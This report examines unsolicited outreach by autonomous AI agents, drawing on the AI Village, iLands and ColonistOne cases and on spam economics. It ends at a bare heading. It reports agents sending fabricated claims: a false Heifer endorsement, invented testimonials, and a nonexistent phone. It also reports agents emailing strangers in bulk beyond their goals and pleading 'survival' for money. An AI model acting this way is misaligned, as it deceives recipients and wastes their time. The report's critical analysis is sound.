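# Unsolicited outreach at scale by AI agents and the burden on recipients

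## What unsolicited outreach by an AI agent is

Unsolicited outreach by an AI agent is contact that a software agent makes with a person who did not request or agree to it beforehand. The contact may be an email, a direct message, a web form or a phone call. An AI agent, in this sense, is a system that runs on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and takes actions with some autonomy. The AI Weirdness blog post *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* explains that an agent's generated text goes straight into another program as a command, while a chatbot's text appears in a window for the user to read. An agent can therefore send a letter to a stranger as well as draft it.

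Suppose a flat owner with a leaking tap tells an agent to find a plumber who can come this week at a fair price. The agent finds forty plumbers within driving distance and writes to all of them. The flat owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is whoever set up and runs the agent, which could be the flat owner or a company that sells an assistant. The platform is the company that hosts the agent or supplies its mailbox and phone line. The forty plumbers are the recipients, and at least thirty-nine of them will spend time on a message that brings them no work.

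A version of this is already a consumer product. Google lets people searching for a local service fill in one form, then calls several nearby businesses and emails the user their quotes, usually in about half an hour. Google is both operator and platform, and the user is the principal. Symes (2025) reported in *Google's AI Is Calling* that these calls to plumbing businesses rose by over 650% in November 2025, that plumbers answered 66% of them, and that most of the calls to home-service trades ended without a price because the business wanted to see the job first. The figures come from Invoca, which sells software for handling such calls, and total volumes had been negligible until that autumn, so the growth rate is weak evidence about plumbers in general.

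In other cases the roles are harder to identify. Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a pitch from an agent that named its operator as Lee, an AI researcher in Arizona who had given it a small budget and a mission to build something useful. Operator and principal are presumably the same person. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a letter that an agent sent to the security writer Bruce Schneier. The agent wrote that it had a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It had three rules: don't borrow the operator's identity, don't forge documents or defeat identity checks, and don't claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asks. None limited how many strangers it could write to. It also claimed to have set up its own mail server. If so, there was no outside mailbox provider on the sending side to notice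 the volume. Both accounts of the set-up come from the agents themselves, which makes them weak evidence.

### From instruction to contact

A human sender who wanted something from strangers had to decide repeatedly whether another letter was worth writing. With an AI agent, the principal may only supply a one-sentence goal that doesn't mention contacting anyone. The agents in AI Village, a non-profit's public experiment, had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, the AI chose to do this by emailing strangers.

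The next steps are finding targets, finding their addresses, and drafting the messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of fraud, timed this kind of work. The researchers built a tool that looked people up online and wrote each of them a tailored email, then did the same work by hand for four targets. By hand, gathering the information took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person, and writing the email took another 10 minutes and 10 seconds. The tool did both for about four cents in model fees and required no human time. At those rates, forty tailored emails would take a person more than 22 hours, while an agent could produce them for about $1.60.

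That comparison overstates the agent's advantage in the leaking tap example, since nobody researches a plumber for 23 minutes. A person would paste the same three lines forty times or, more likely, give up after five. Four cents was also the price of a short, fixed routine in 2024, and an agent that browses freely can cost more. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on a broader range of work tasks and found that people cost $24.79 per task on average, while agents cost $0.94 to $2.39, depending on the model. That gap is smaller but still at least tenfold.

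In the phishing experiment, a person took about a minute to check each of the tool's emails before it went out, even when nothing needed changing. At that rate, forty emails need about forty minutes of review. This makes human review by far the most time-consuming step left, and so the obvious one to drop.

*I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* describes these steps from the recipient's side. Jay, who makes a database program, left a comment about it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread of more than a thousand comments. Two agents found the comment, read the product's website, found an email address and wrote. One offered a report on competitors for $20. The other quoted Jay's remark that two customers had dropped a rival product, and asked why the site was then running a 40% discount. Jay rather liked the emails, but complains that such a message no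 longer implies that somebody spent a few minutes on it, time that used to limit how many anyone could send.

Readers relied on that limit too. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, writes that a fairly long, well-written email was probably worth opening because it had taken effort. Now both the text and the list of targets take seconds to produce. Agents also add persuasion that their users didn't ask for. AI Productivity describes a developer whose agent wrote to car dealers and, unprompted, told them that the first to meet his price would get the business.

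Sending an email has cost almost nothing for decades, so agents save little there, but they do change the pace. In one case described in *AI Weirdness*, an agent sent the blog's writer six messages within a minute. Agents save more on phone calls, because a person can make only one at a time and has to wait on hold. A user told CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that an agent had saved her several calls and about 40 minutes in booking an appointment with her electric company.

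Following up used to take memory and some nerve, because a person who has heard nothing after two emails usually starts to feel like a nuisance. JackMiniAI (2026), a blog in an agent's voice, reports that the agent sent 124 cold emails and that, when it gets an out-of-office reply, it automatically schedules another message for the day after the recipient returns. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* describes what happened to Reece Rogers, a writer for *Wired* who took an errand through RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people. He ignored one message in the evening. By the next day the agent had sent ten more, as often as every 30 minutes, and it later wrote to his work email. Rogers had started the contact by applying for the job, but he had not asked for the ten follow-ups.

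Agents can save their users time, but they also send messages that those users probably wouldn't have sent themselves. By his own account, the car buyer could have written emails as good as his agent's, but the agent wrote to twenty dealerships at once, which most buyers would never bother to do. Another user told CBS News that his agent had spared him roughly 2,800 hours of finding advertising leads and doing personal chores, which is well over a year of full-time work. He would probably never have done much of that work himself, and where it involves writing to people, it adds new messages to their inboxes.

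### What the messages are for

Sales is the most familiar purpose, and Jay's two emails are typical, since the sender wants money and offers something in return. In a private errand, the agent's principal is the customer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* mentions a developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, whose agent emailed with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price. Dealers and plumbers want enquiries, so errands are the outreach that recipients are most likely to welcome, at least until there are too many enquiries for the number of jobs.

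Research requests ask for expertise or data and often offer nothing in return. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that an agent asked Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology for his data on possibly fraudulent papers. He refused because the data was sensitive and he could not tell where it would end up. Some of these requests concern the agents themselves. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that Cameron Berg published a paper on whether language models report subjective experience and, a couple of months later, received an email from an agent calling itself Isabella Cognita.

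Advocacy is the category with the least evidence so far. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, includes petition drives by campaign groups and political canvassing among its examples of benign outreach, but these examples are hypothetical.

The newest purpose is to cover an agent's own running costs. Model providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, so running an agent all day costs money. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that agents on iLands, a platform where users set up agents that look for paid work, offer strangers small services and can put the earnings towards tokens. These messages look like sales pitches or research questions, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which purpose they serve. It is also less clear who the principal is, because the user who created the agent might in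 theory profit from it but may never have wanted anything from the recipient.

### Why "spam" fits badly

Much of this outreach would ordinarily be called spam. Under a well-known test from Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists for filtering mail, a message is spam only if it is both unsolicited and bulk. Unsolicited means that the recipient has not given verifiable permission, and bulk means that the message belongs to a larger collection, "all having substantively identical content". A message with only one of these properties is normal email. Spamhaus gives job and sales enquiries as examples of unsolicited email that is not bulk, and subscriber newsletters as an example of bulk email that recipients have agreed to receive. The test does not depend on what the message is about.

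Under a more technical definition, a message is spam if the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant, because the same message would suit many other people equally well, and if the recipient has not given deliberate, explicit and still-revocable permission. The basic test goes back at least to Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), when writing to a million people meant sending them all the same message.

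Under this definition, if the agent pastes one enquiry to forty plumbers, the batch is spam because it is both unsolicited and bulk, although each plumber would take the message for an ordinary customer's. If the agent adds a line to each about the firm's reviews and opening hours, the batch starts to look like forty separate pieces of normal email, though the plumbers are no better off. A strict reader could reply that forty paraphrases of one request are still "substantively identical", and for a leaking tap that seems right. That argument is much harder to make about the question on Jay's discount, which would have made no sense to anyone else.

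A recipient cannot see whether a message is part of a bulk campaign. Danjou had no way of knowing whether the agent had sent personalised pitches to 500 other people the same day. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, the developer Kgomo applies Spamhaus's test to a tailored email from an agent and cannot tell whether it is bulk, because one message does not reveal the campaign behind it. Earlier bulk mailers had a mailing list, but an agent can pick each target after writing to the last one, so no list exists until the sending is over. The bulk may also come from many separate senders. If forty flat owners each have an agent, and each agent writes once to the same plumber, the plumber gets forty messages.

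Mail filters infer that email is unsolicited and sent in bulk, without direct proof. According to CircleID, many blocklist entries rely on spamtraps, which are addresses that nobody has ever given out, so anyone who writes to one is presumably writing to many other people who never asked. An agent that takes a named person's address from that person's own website is unlikely to hit a spamtrap. Large internet providers often use a blunter standard, "mail our users complain about". This standard can catch tailored messages, but a polite and relevant email probably draws fewer complaints than it would if recipients could see the other five hundred emails the agent sent.

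Other definitions classify messages differently but don't resolve much. *The working definition of spam* drops the requirement of identical text and counts any unrequested message sent to two or more recipients. This includes tailored campaigns, but also a person who writes to two plumbers. CAUCE's *How do you define spam* records that some people think only consent matters, regardless of numbers, which would make a single unsolicited job enquiry spam. The emailexpert article proposes that mail is almost certainly spam if no human decided to send it. That test fits AI Village but is less helpful for the flat owner, who decided to have plumbers contacted but not which ones or how many.

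### Opt-in, opt-out and the sum of the messages

Most of these tests depend on permission, and rules for it take two standard forms. An opt-in rule requires the recipient's permission before contact, while an opt-out rule allows contact until the recipient refuses. Spamhaus's "still-revocable" permission is an opt-in standard for bulk mail. The unsubscribe link that iLands added after complaints is an opt-out, and Koebler found that it covers either a single email or everything from iLands. It doesn't apply to agents that run elsewhere.

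Neither rule works well for the plumbers. Strict opt-in would forbid the flat owner's agent to write to any of them, though they publish their addresses so that people with leaking taps will write. Opt-out lets every new sender write once, which could add up to a lot of mail when anybody can start an agent in an afternoon. Much then depends on whether publishing an address counts as permission, and for what. *The working definition of spam* lets a recipient request mail implicitly, whereas Spamhaus's technical version requires the request to be explicit. Jay's own position, narrower than the first definition and more practical than the second, is that a comment on Hacker News invites a reply there but not an email. By the same reasoning, a plumber's contact page invites questions about plumbing and little else.

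Suppose, though, that every message respects that line. Customers who used to ask three plumbers now have their agents ask forty, and each customer still hires one. Plumbers as a group then handle about thirteen times as many enquiries for the same amount of work. Every enquiry is honest, relevant and sent to a business that advertises for custom, and no single customer has done anything a plumber could reasonably object to. Kgomo sees the same difficulty with well-made pitches, each of which might deserve a moment, because the recipient does not have time for all of them. The question is what principals, operators and platforms owe a recipient when messages that may be harmless individually are harmful in total.

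## Recorded cases of agents writing to strangers

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, AI agents in three projects wrote to strangers, and the records are complete enough to trace each case from the first instruction to the last message. Agents in AI Village, a non-profit experiment, wrote to charities, journalists and famous programmers. Agents on iLands, a platform where agents look for paid work, wrote to anyone who might have work to offer. ColonistOne, a single agent, sent more than two thousand emails, nearly all of them to researchers.

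Outsiders know about these emails mostly because recipients complained in public, and people who do that tend to have an audience already, such as a well-known programmer, a philosopher and several journalists. Someone without an audience would probably just delete the message, and someone who liked it would have little reason to post about it. The only totals come from whoever ran the agents, and they don't include a full record of which messages arrived. The cases are therefore good evidence of how this outreach starts, but a poor basis for estimating how much of it there is.

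### AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run AI Village since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, a Google account with a working mailbox, and access to a group chat. Staff post a goal in the chat, usually a new one each week, and then interfere as little as possible to see what the agents do on their own.

The agents were already writing to strangers some weeks before the emails that made the project notorious. In autumn 2025 their goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, built a web tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the four Claude agents then set out to promote it to charities. For a second goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, Tekofsky reports a total of about 300 attempted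 emails in two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

The word "attempted" seems to be a later correction. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, quotes the December 2025 version of the same post, in which the agents sent about 300 emails. Both versions mention the invented addresses, so the project wasn't hiding anything, but the 300 emails were attempts, and far fewer people were bothered.

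The emails that reached recipients often contained false claims. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives answered two different agents, and both declined the tool. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as social proof. The other agents repeated the claim and exaggerated it over dozens of emails, writing first that Heifer had found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer had adopted it and was deploying it around the world. The Opus agent wrote the false version even though its memory file included a note of the refusal it had received, alongside the other agent's claim. Tekofsky found no passage in which any agent stated an intention to deceive.

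Most of the Claude agents began their puzzle game emails accurately, but after five to ten emails they started to invent things, including teachers who used the game as a warm-up, testimonials, and player numbers. These inventions did not come from a misread refusal. Sonnet 4.5, however, claimed from the outset to have followed one gaming channel "for years". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 each wrote seven emails. Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5's included the Heifer claim and made-up endorsements. Seven emails each is too few to rank the models. It matters more to recipients that the falsehoods built up as the sending went on, so the fortieth person on the list probably got a less honest email than the first.

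None of this stopped the emailing. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was "do random acts of kindness", and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. Willison worked out what had happened from the day's records, which he downloaded from the project's public site. The agent wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, at 10:28, and to Rob Pike, who co-created the language Go, at 10:43. It found Pike's address on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a published change brings up the author's email address, which the ordinary page doesn't show, so Pike's address was public only as a by-product of his work on Go.

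The agent took about six minutes to find the address, write six paragraphs and send them, and it spent much of that time working out which buttons to press in Gmail. It then listed candidates for its fourth act of kindness, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Meanwhile, an agent running on GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, and added that no reply was needed. The unsolicited email to Pike was less considerate. It closed with a notice that the project publishes all conversations with its agents by default, so he should not share anything he wanted to keep private.

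He posted on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry. He was furious that an industry spending trillions on equipment should have a machine thank him for striving for simpler software, and the minute it takes to read a thank-you note was hardly part of his complaint. Willison objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it, and argued that the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with a human. He also noticed people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the email carried the name of its model.

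Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that staff had now changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that they should probably have done so when the poverty emails began, though he thought the time wasted was minimal. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended the experiment, saying it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. He is probably right about the time, at least for the Christmas emails. But by his own account, Pike's anger and the wider reaction prompted the change. Staff had not made it after the agents' some 300 earlier attempts to reach charities and journalists, many of which contained falsehoods.

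The project later went further. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that before an agent contacts a real person, it must now submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the request only if the message would give the recipient substantial value. Staff introduced this rule because agents often overestimated how much their outreach was worth to people, or did not consider it at all. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. The rule restores the human check that agents had made it tempting to drop. This is manageable for about fifteen agents that run for twenty hours a week, but iLands has several thousand times as many agents.

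### iLands

iLands opened to the public on 27 July 2026. Its users need no programming skills. They choose a name and a personality, and the platform supplies an agent that runs on a commercial language model and can act while its user is away.

The agent also gets a budget. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), a Croatian article whose title means "How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks", explains the rules. iLands uses its own tokens, which cost about a dollar per thousand. A new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens and uses some each time it runs its language model or generates a file. When the balance runs out, the agent goes dormant, and waking it takes at least another 3,000 tokens. One agent in the article, Lelo, drew caricatures and wrote birthday jokes for sale. It started with 5,000 tokens, earned 1,050 in eleven days and spent all 6,050.

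iLands agents did not need instructions to email strangers. The user gave each agent a character, the platform gave it a balance that ran down, and the agent had to find customers. According to Lider, agents discovered in September that they could write to people outside the platform, and began searching the web for contact details of companies, journalists and website owners. Another agent in the article, Kaja, wrote on its own initiative to two Slovenian firms and offered to design them a video surveillance sign that complied with Slovenian data protection law. Neither firm replied to Kaja or to the reporter, who wrote to ask about the email and apologise for it.

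The agents tended to pick people whose public work gave them a reason to write, as with Jay's comment on Hacker News. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, has a poem on his website's error page that repeats an old story about where the "404" error got its name. An agent calling itself Leo Ashford wrote to correct him and then offered to do his research. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith counts over a dozen such pitches in three days, at around $25 each. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* reports that agents also wrote to administrators of Mastodon, a social network made up of many small servers. These administrators are often volunteers, and they have no large moderation team to handle the extra mail.

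Other pitches were much less well targeted. Koebler lists an agent that offered to describe what is on street view, one that had found small problems in obscure, out-of-print maps, and one that asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is. Koebler's outlet received three more emails in the few hours Koebler spent writing the article. Smith and Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had already documented the same flood of pitches.

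Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, has given the best count from a single recipient. He noticed the first emails on 9 September and told Koebler that roughly 40 had arrived over the following week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work. Mint, summarising a *Nature* report of 25 September, puts the number at over 50 in one week. The two numbers may cover different weeks, or Sebo may have counted again. He is an unusual target, because an agent that will go dormant without money has an obvious reason to write to someone who studies whether that matters. Academics in unrelated fields presumably got fewer emails.

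Mint also reports that iLands displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents by 25 September. If each of Sebo's forty emails came from a different agent, only about one agent in two thousand wrote to him. He would have received the same emails that week even if the other agents had written to no one. In that case, a limit on how much each agent may send would hardly have helped him, which is why this report later covers proposals for caps across agents.

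### "No human orchestration"

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, publicly apologised to Sebo. He wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was just as real. Nobody outside the company can check the review, but the claim is plausible. Kaja's emails are consistent with it, since the reporter evidently hadn't asked for them.

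The claim is also narrow. iLands had built agents that stop when their money runs out, given them a way to write to anyone, and left them to find income. After that, nobody needed to orchestrate the outreach. Lijin Chen, the co-founder, told *Nature* that the company had not expected agents to go looking for research collaborations. That is easy to believe, but it would be harder to believe that the company had not expected sales pitches, since Koebler describes paid gig work as the platform's entire purpose.

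The emails do not seem to have earned much. Inc. Russia, in another summary of the *Nature* report, cites Tang as saying that users still buy about 80% of the tokens their agents run on. The rest come from all other sources, including agents' sales to other users of the platform. All of Lelo's income came from one such user. Chen knew of no case in which an agent and a researcher had ended up working together. One pitch to Koebler's outlet was a story tip that agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying". If that is typical, recipients gave up time for emails that brought the senders next to nothing.

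Their reactions varied. Sebo didn't answer, partly because there were so many emails and partly because he didn't know how he should respond. An agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a portrait for $20 and called the payment vital to its survival. He was more amused than annoyed. Smith, a freelancer, was insulted because the agents were offering to do the kind of work he lives on. Jay, who received only two emails, thought they were decent examples of the form. The number of messages probably explains some of these differences, but Smith's complaint would apply even to a single email.

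Similar letters have reached other researchers, though it isn't clear that iLands agents sent them. Tom's Guide's *'I'm not trying to convince you of anything'*, which draws on a *New York Times* report, describes an agent that asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to fund its continued existence. Another wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, about his paper on how to think about AI minds, and said that the paper addressed questions it faced. These appeals are more awkward to decline than an offer of a $20 research brief, because saying no feels more like refusing someone in need. The agent's distress may be only text that suits the situation, but the recipient still has to decide what to make of it, which takes longer than deleting an advertisement.

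Smith had asked Tang for comment by 11 September and received none. By 15 September Tang had apologised and the emails carried the unsubscribe link. He said that the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop further contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which presumably means preventing several agents from writing to the same person. iLands also told *Nature* that it already had anti-spam filters, though these let forty emails through to one professor in a week. Chen acknowledged that the company could not guarantee that agents would always behave, especially when users encouraged them to misbehave. Lider put the number of active agents at more than 90,000 in October, so the complaints did not obviously slow the platform's growth.

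### ColonistOne

ColonistOne's only operator, Jack Parnell, knew about the emails and let them continue. According to *Strange new world*, a Hindustan Times interview with the agent and Parnell, its creator, he is a software developer in Norfolk, England, who runs TheColony.ai, a social media site for AI agents. In February 2026 he gave ColonistOne the job of marketing the site, along with an email address and a GitHub account. The agent runs on a Claude Opus model and uses about 460 notes it has written as its memory.

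Between 1 June and 3 September, the agent sent 2,150 emails. Around 50 were story pitches to journalists, and almost all the rest went to researchers in fields including ecology and philosophy. In each letter to a researcher, the agent described something that had gone wrong in its work and asked whether it had merely reinvented a result from the recipient's field and, if not, what it should read. According to the agent, every letter went to one named person, was about that person's own research, stated that the sender was an AI, and sold nothing.

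Parnell himself called this marketing campaign "rather unexpected", and it is unclear how asking academics about ecology would persuade them to join a social network for AI agents. The emails eventually got TheColony.ai into a national newspaper, though nothing in the interview suggests that Parnell or the agent had planned this. In AI Village, an agent turned a vague goal into emails. Parnell's goal was more specific, but his agent's emails strayed further from it.

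The agent mentions a cap of 50 emails a day but doesn't say who set it. The cap would have allowed 4,750 emails over those 95 days, but ColonistOne sent fewer than half that, about 23 a day on average. The cap may have limited ColonistOne on its busiest days, but it can't explain the total. The cost can't explain it either. Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent, or 12 to 15 cents per email even if the emails account for the whole bill.

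About 60 researchers replied, or just under 3%. The agent writes warmly of dozens of busy academics who answered in detail, and says several told it plainly that it was wrong, as it had asked them to do. But the 60 also include people who were angry, told it not to write again, or tried to break it, and Hindustan Times gives no breakdown. The other 2,090 emails are harder still to interpret. Some may have gone to spam, and others may have interested or annoyed the people who read them. None of the nine researchers it wrote to at Indian institutions had replied.

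One professor complained to Parnell rather than to the agent. ColonistOne then emailed the professor to object to this "escalation strategy". The agent says it has not written again to recipients who told it they didn't want its letters. That would amount to a suppression list, a record of people who have refused contact, but outsiders can't see it, and it only covers people who reply.

Parnell says he let the emails continue because he wanted to give the agent "creative autonomy". He thinks of it as a well-behaved 32-year-old with whom he has built up trust since February, which helps explain why he felt no need to supervise it. But ColonistOne runs only when Parnell starts a session, so over those three months he must have started many of the sessions in which it wrote to strangers, whether or not he read the emails.

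Nobody seems to know why the emails stopped. The agent's notes contain no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell. The detailed session logs are kept for only 30 days, and those for that week were gone by the time the newspaper asked. ColonistOne says only that it hasn't started another round. It also can't always tell which model wrote what. When the main model refuses a request, the system may switch to an older one, which handled about 4% of the logged steps between late July and late September. All of this comes from the agent or from Parnell, so the figures deserve some caution, although neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the number of strangers contacted.

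### Telephone calls

None of these agents used a telephone. An AI Village agent running on OpenAI's o3 model insisted that it had a phone and could call event venues for its team, but Tekofsky lists this claim among the agent's convenient falsehoods.

The nearest telephone equivalent is Google's service that calls local businesses for quotes. Its instructions are much clearer than those in the email cases, because each call concerns a particular job. Plumbers picked up about two-thirds of these calls, while ColonistOne got replies to fewer than 3% of its emails. That gap is weak evidence of which was more welcome, because a plumber has to pick up to find out whether the caller is a customer, while a researcher can dismiss an email from its subject line. The plumbers' answer rate also comes without a total number of calls and doesn't show whether they minded being called.

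## What cheap messages cost the people who receive them

A sender has reason to write to one more person whenever the chance of success, multiplied by what a success is worth, exceeds the cost of sending. With p for the chance, v for the value and c for the cost, the rule is:

p × v > c

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) collected estimates for advertising by post, which cost between $250 and $1,000 per thousand people reached and drew responses from about 2.15% of them. At the lower price, a million letters cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 responses, at roughly $12 each, so a firm that earns less than that per response loses money. Email spam cost under $80 per million messages. If a sale is worth $100 to the sender, one in 400 letters must lead to a sale to cover the sender's costs, compared with one in 1.25 million spam emails.

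Tailored letters used to be among the more expensive messages to send because somebody had to write them. In the phishing experiment, researching and writing one email by hand took more than 33 minutes, or about $11 of labor at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. If the whole price of a $25 report, a typical price on iLands, is profit, a seller writing by hand breaks even only if nearly half the recipients buy. The automated tool in the same experiment cost four cents per email, so one buyer in 625 is enough.

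The rule includes only the sender's own costs and gains, so the recipient's time is what economists call an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on somebody else. When c falls, the sender can profitably message people further down the list, who are less likely to want the message. The volume therefore rises, and the average message becomes less relevant. Public offices have seen volume rise in this way without any AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a study of Boston, where reports from residents rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

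At four cents, a tailored email still costs about 500 times as much as bulk spam did. Sending one to each of 350 million people would cost $14 million, so tailored outreach will probably stay more selective than bulk spam. But the rule also assumes that someone does the calculation. The AI Village agent that thanked Rob Pike had nothing to sell, and the project's staff found that agents often overestimated how much their messages were worth to people. An agent that overestimates p or v will send more messages than it should under the rule, and its operator may not notice when each mistake costs pennies.

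### Adding up the recipient's side

Unsolicited messages burden recipients in three ways. The easiest to measure is the total time they take, which is the number of messages multiplied by the time spent on each. They also interrupt people, who then have to find their place again in their work. Finally, recipients may miss messages they wanted because those were buried among the rest or blocked by a filter that had to become stricter.

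ColonistOne, the agent that wrote mostly to researchers, sent 2,150 emails over 95 days. Nobody timed the recipients, but if each email took two minutes to read and deal with, they spent about 72 hours in total. Assuming their time is worth $30 an hour, that is a dollar per email, or $2,150 altogether. ColonistOne's operator paid $80 to $100 a month to run it, or roughly $250 to $310 over the same period.

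| Assumed average time per email | Total time | Value at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 hours | $180 |
| 30 seconds | 18 hours | $540 |
| 2 minutes | 72 hours | $2,150 |
| 5 minutes | 179 hours | $5,375 |

If recipients spent more than roughly 15 seconds per email, the emails cost them more than they cost the operator. They probably did spend that long, because the emails were about their own research and ended in a question. This isn't certain, since someone who deletes a message after reading the subject line might spend only ten seconds on it.

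An average also doesn't show how much time each person spent. Suppose the 60 or so researchers who replied took twenty minutes each and everyone else took thirty seconds. The total is then about 37 hours, 20 of them spent by the people who replied. Most of those people presumably thought the letter deserved an answer, so it would be odd to count all their time as a loss. The other 17 hours are more clearly a loss, because they were spread over more than two thousand people who got nothing from the letter. The 17-hour figure is too high if many of the emails went straight to spam folders.

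Thirty seconds is very little for any one person, and whether many such small losses of time add up to a serious wrong is a moral question for later. But each recipient has to deal with the messages from all the senders combined. If thirty agents each worked through ColonistOne's list with the same two-minute letters, every researcher on it would lose an hour. Jeff Sebo, the philosopher who received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, would have needed 80 minutes to spend two minutes on each.

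Senders mostly see their own results. Wisp's *How I Use AI Agents to Send 1000 Personalized Email for Outreach* describes how the founder of a blogging tool had agents email about 970 developers who kept public blogs, and calls the results remarkably good for a cold campaign. If each developer spent two minutes on the email, they spent about 32 hours in total.

Making the messages stop also takes time. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, points out that these emails have no unsubscribe link because he isn't on a mailing list in the usual sense, so he would have to write back to each sender and refuse. One sender told him that this was the third email since early October, each about a different app. Spending a minute to refuse is worthwhile only if the sender, like this one, would otherwise write again, and the recipient usually can't tell whether that is the case.

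Interruptions and lost mail are harder to measure in hours. Kafasis used to check his spam quarantine once a week and considered that a reasonable burden for using email. He now gets dozens of nonsense messages a day and says his filters are overwhelmed. A stricter filter would save him some reading, but it would probably also discard more of the mail he wants. He might never find out what he had missed, so counts of time spent on unwanted messages leave out this loss.

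These figures allow a rough comparison with the sender's rule. The sender profits from the $25 pitch if its success rate is above 0.16%, which covers the four cents of sending. If we also count a dollar for the recipient's time, and the recipient gains nothing from the email, the success rate has to be about 4%. An email with a chance of success between those two rates makes the sender a little money but leaves the sender and recipient, taken together, worse off.

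### What researchers measured in the years of bulk spam

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem when spam meant sending the same advertisement to millions of people. Their measurements are old, but they are still among the few that cover both senders and recipients.

Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its owners' orders. The orders travelled through relay machines, so the researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in some of the emails. Recipients who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the experiment added no spam. On the copy of an online pharmacy, the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

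Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports that the pharmacy campaign sent 347,590,389 emails and got 10,522 site visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails. At an average of nearly $100 each, the sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days.

A spammer paying the market price for delivery would have spent more than $25,000 to send that many emails, and by the sender's rule should have stopped. Storm carried on, and Kanich and colleagues concluded that its owners were probably selling the pharmacy products themselves, so that sending the emails cost them little more than their programmers' wages. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $3.5 million a year. The revenue estimate rests on 28 sales from one campaign, and they warned other researchers not to apply the rates to other settings.

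Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people therefore bore about $100 in costs for every dollar the senders collected. This ratio is cautious because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and the $20 billion estimate is well below the $50 billion that other writers often cited. Rao and Reiley add that the costs would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in filters.

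Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog critical of advertisers, nevertheless listed the study among recent examples of "junk research". Any estimate that prices people's time is open to doubt. Someone who saves five seconds by not having to delete an email doesn't necessarily do five more seconds of work, and multiplying tiny amounts by millions of people can turn a trivial annoyance into an impressive total. The same doubt applies to the 72 hours for ColonistOne. It weakens as the time per message grows, because someone who loses an hour in a week to strangers' emails could have used that hour for something else.

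The hundred-to-one ratio probably doesn't hold for AI agents. Filters stop most bulk spam, and a reader can recognise the rest in about a second. A tailored email is harder to dismiss. Roughly one in 33,000 of the Storm pharmacy emails led to a visit to the website, while about one in 36 of ColonistOne's letters got a reply. Replying to a polite question is different from visiting a pharmacy website, but the gap is so wide that the letters must have held people's attention far more often. Agents send far fewer emails than Storm did, but each email probably takes much more of the recipient's time. Nobody has yet published an estimate of the total burden comparable to Rao and Reiley's.

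### Effort as a signal

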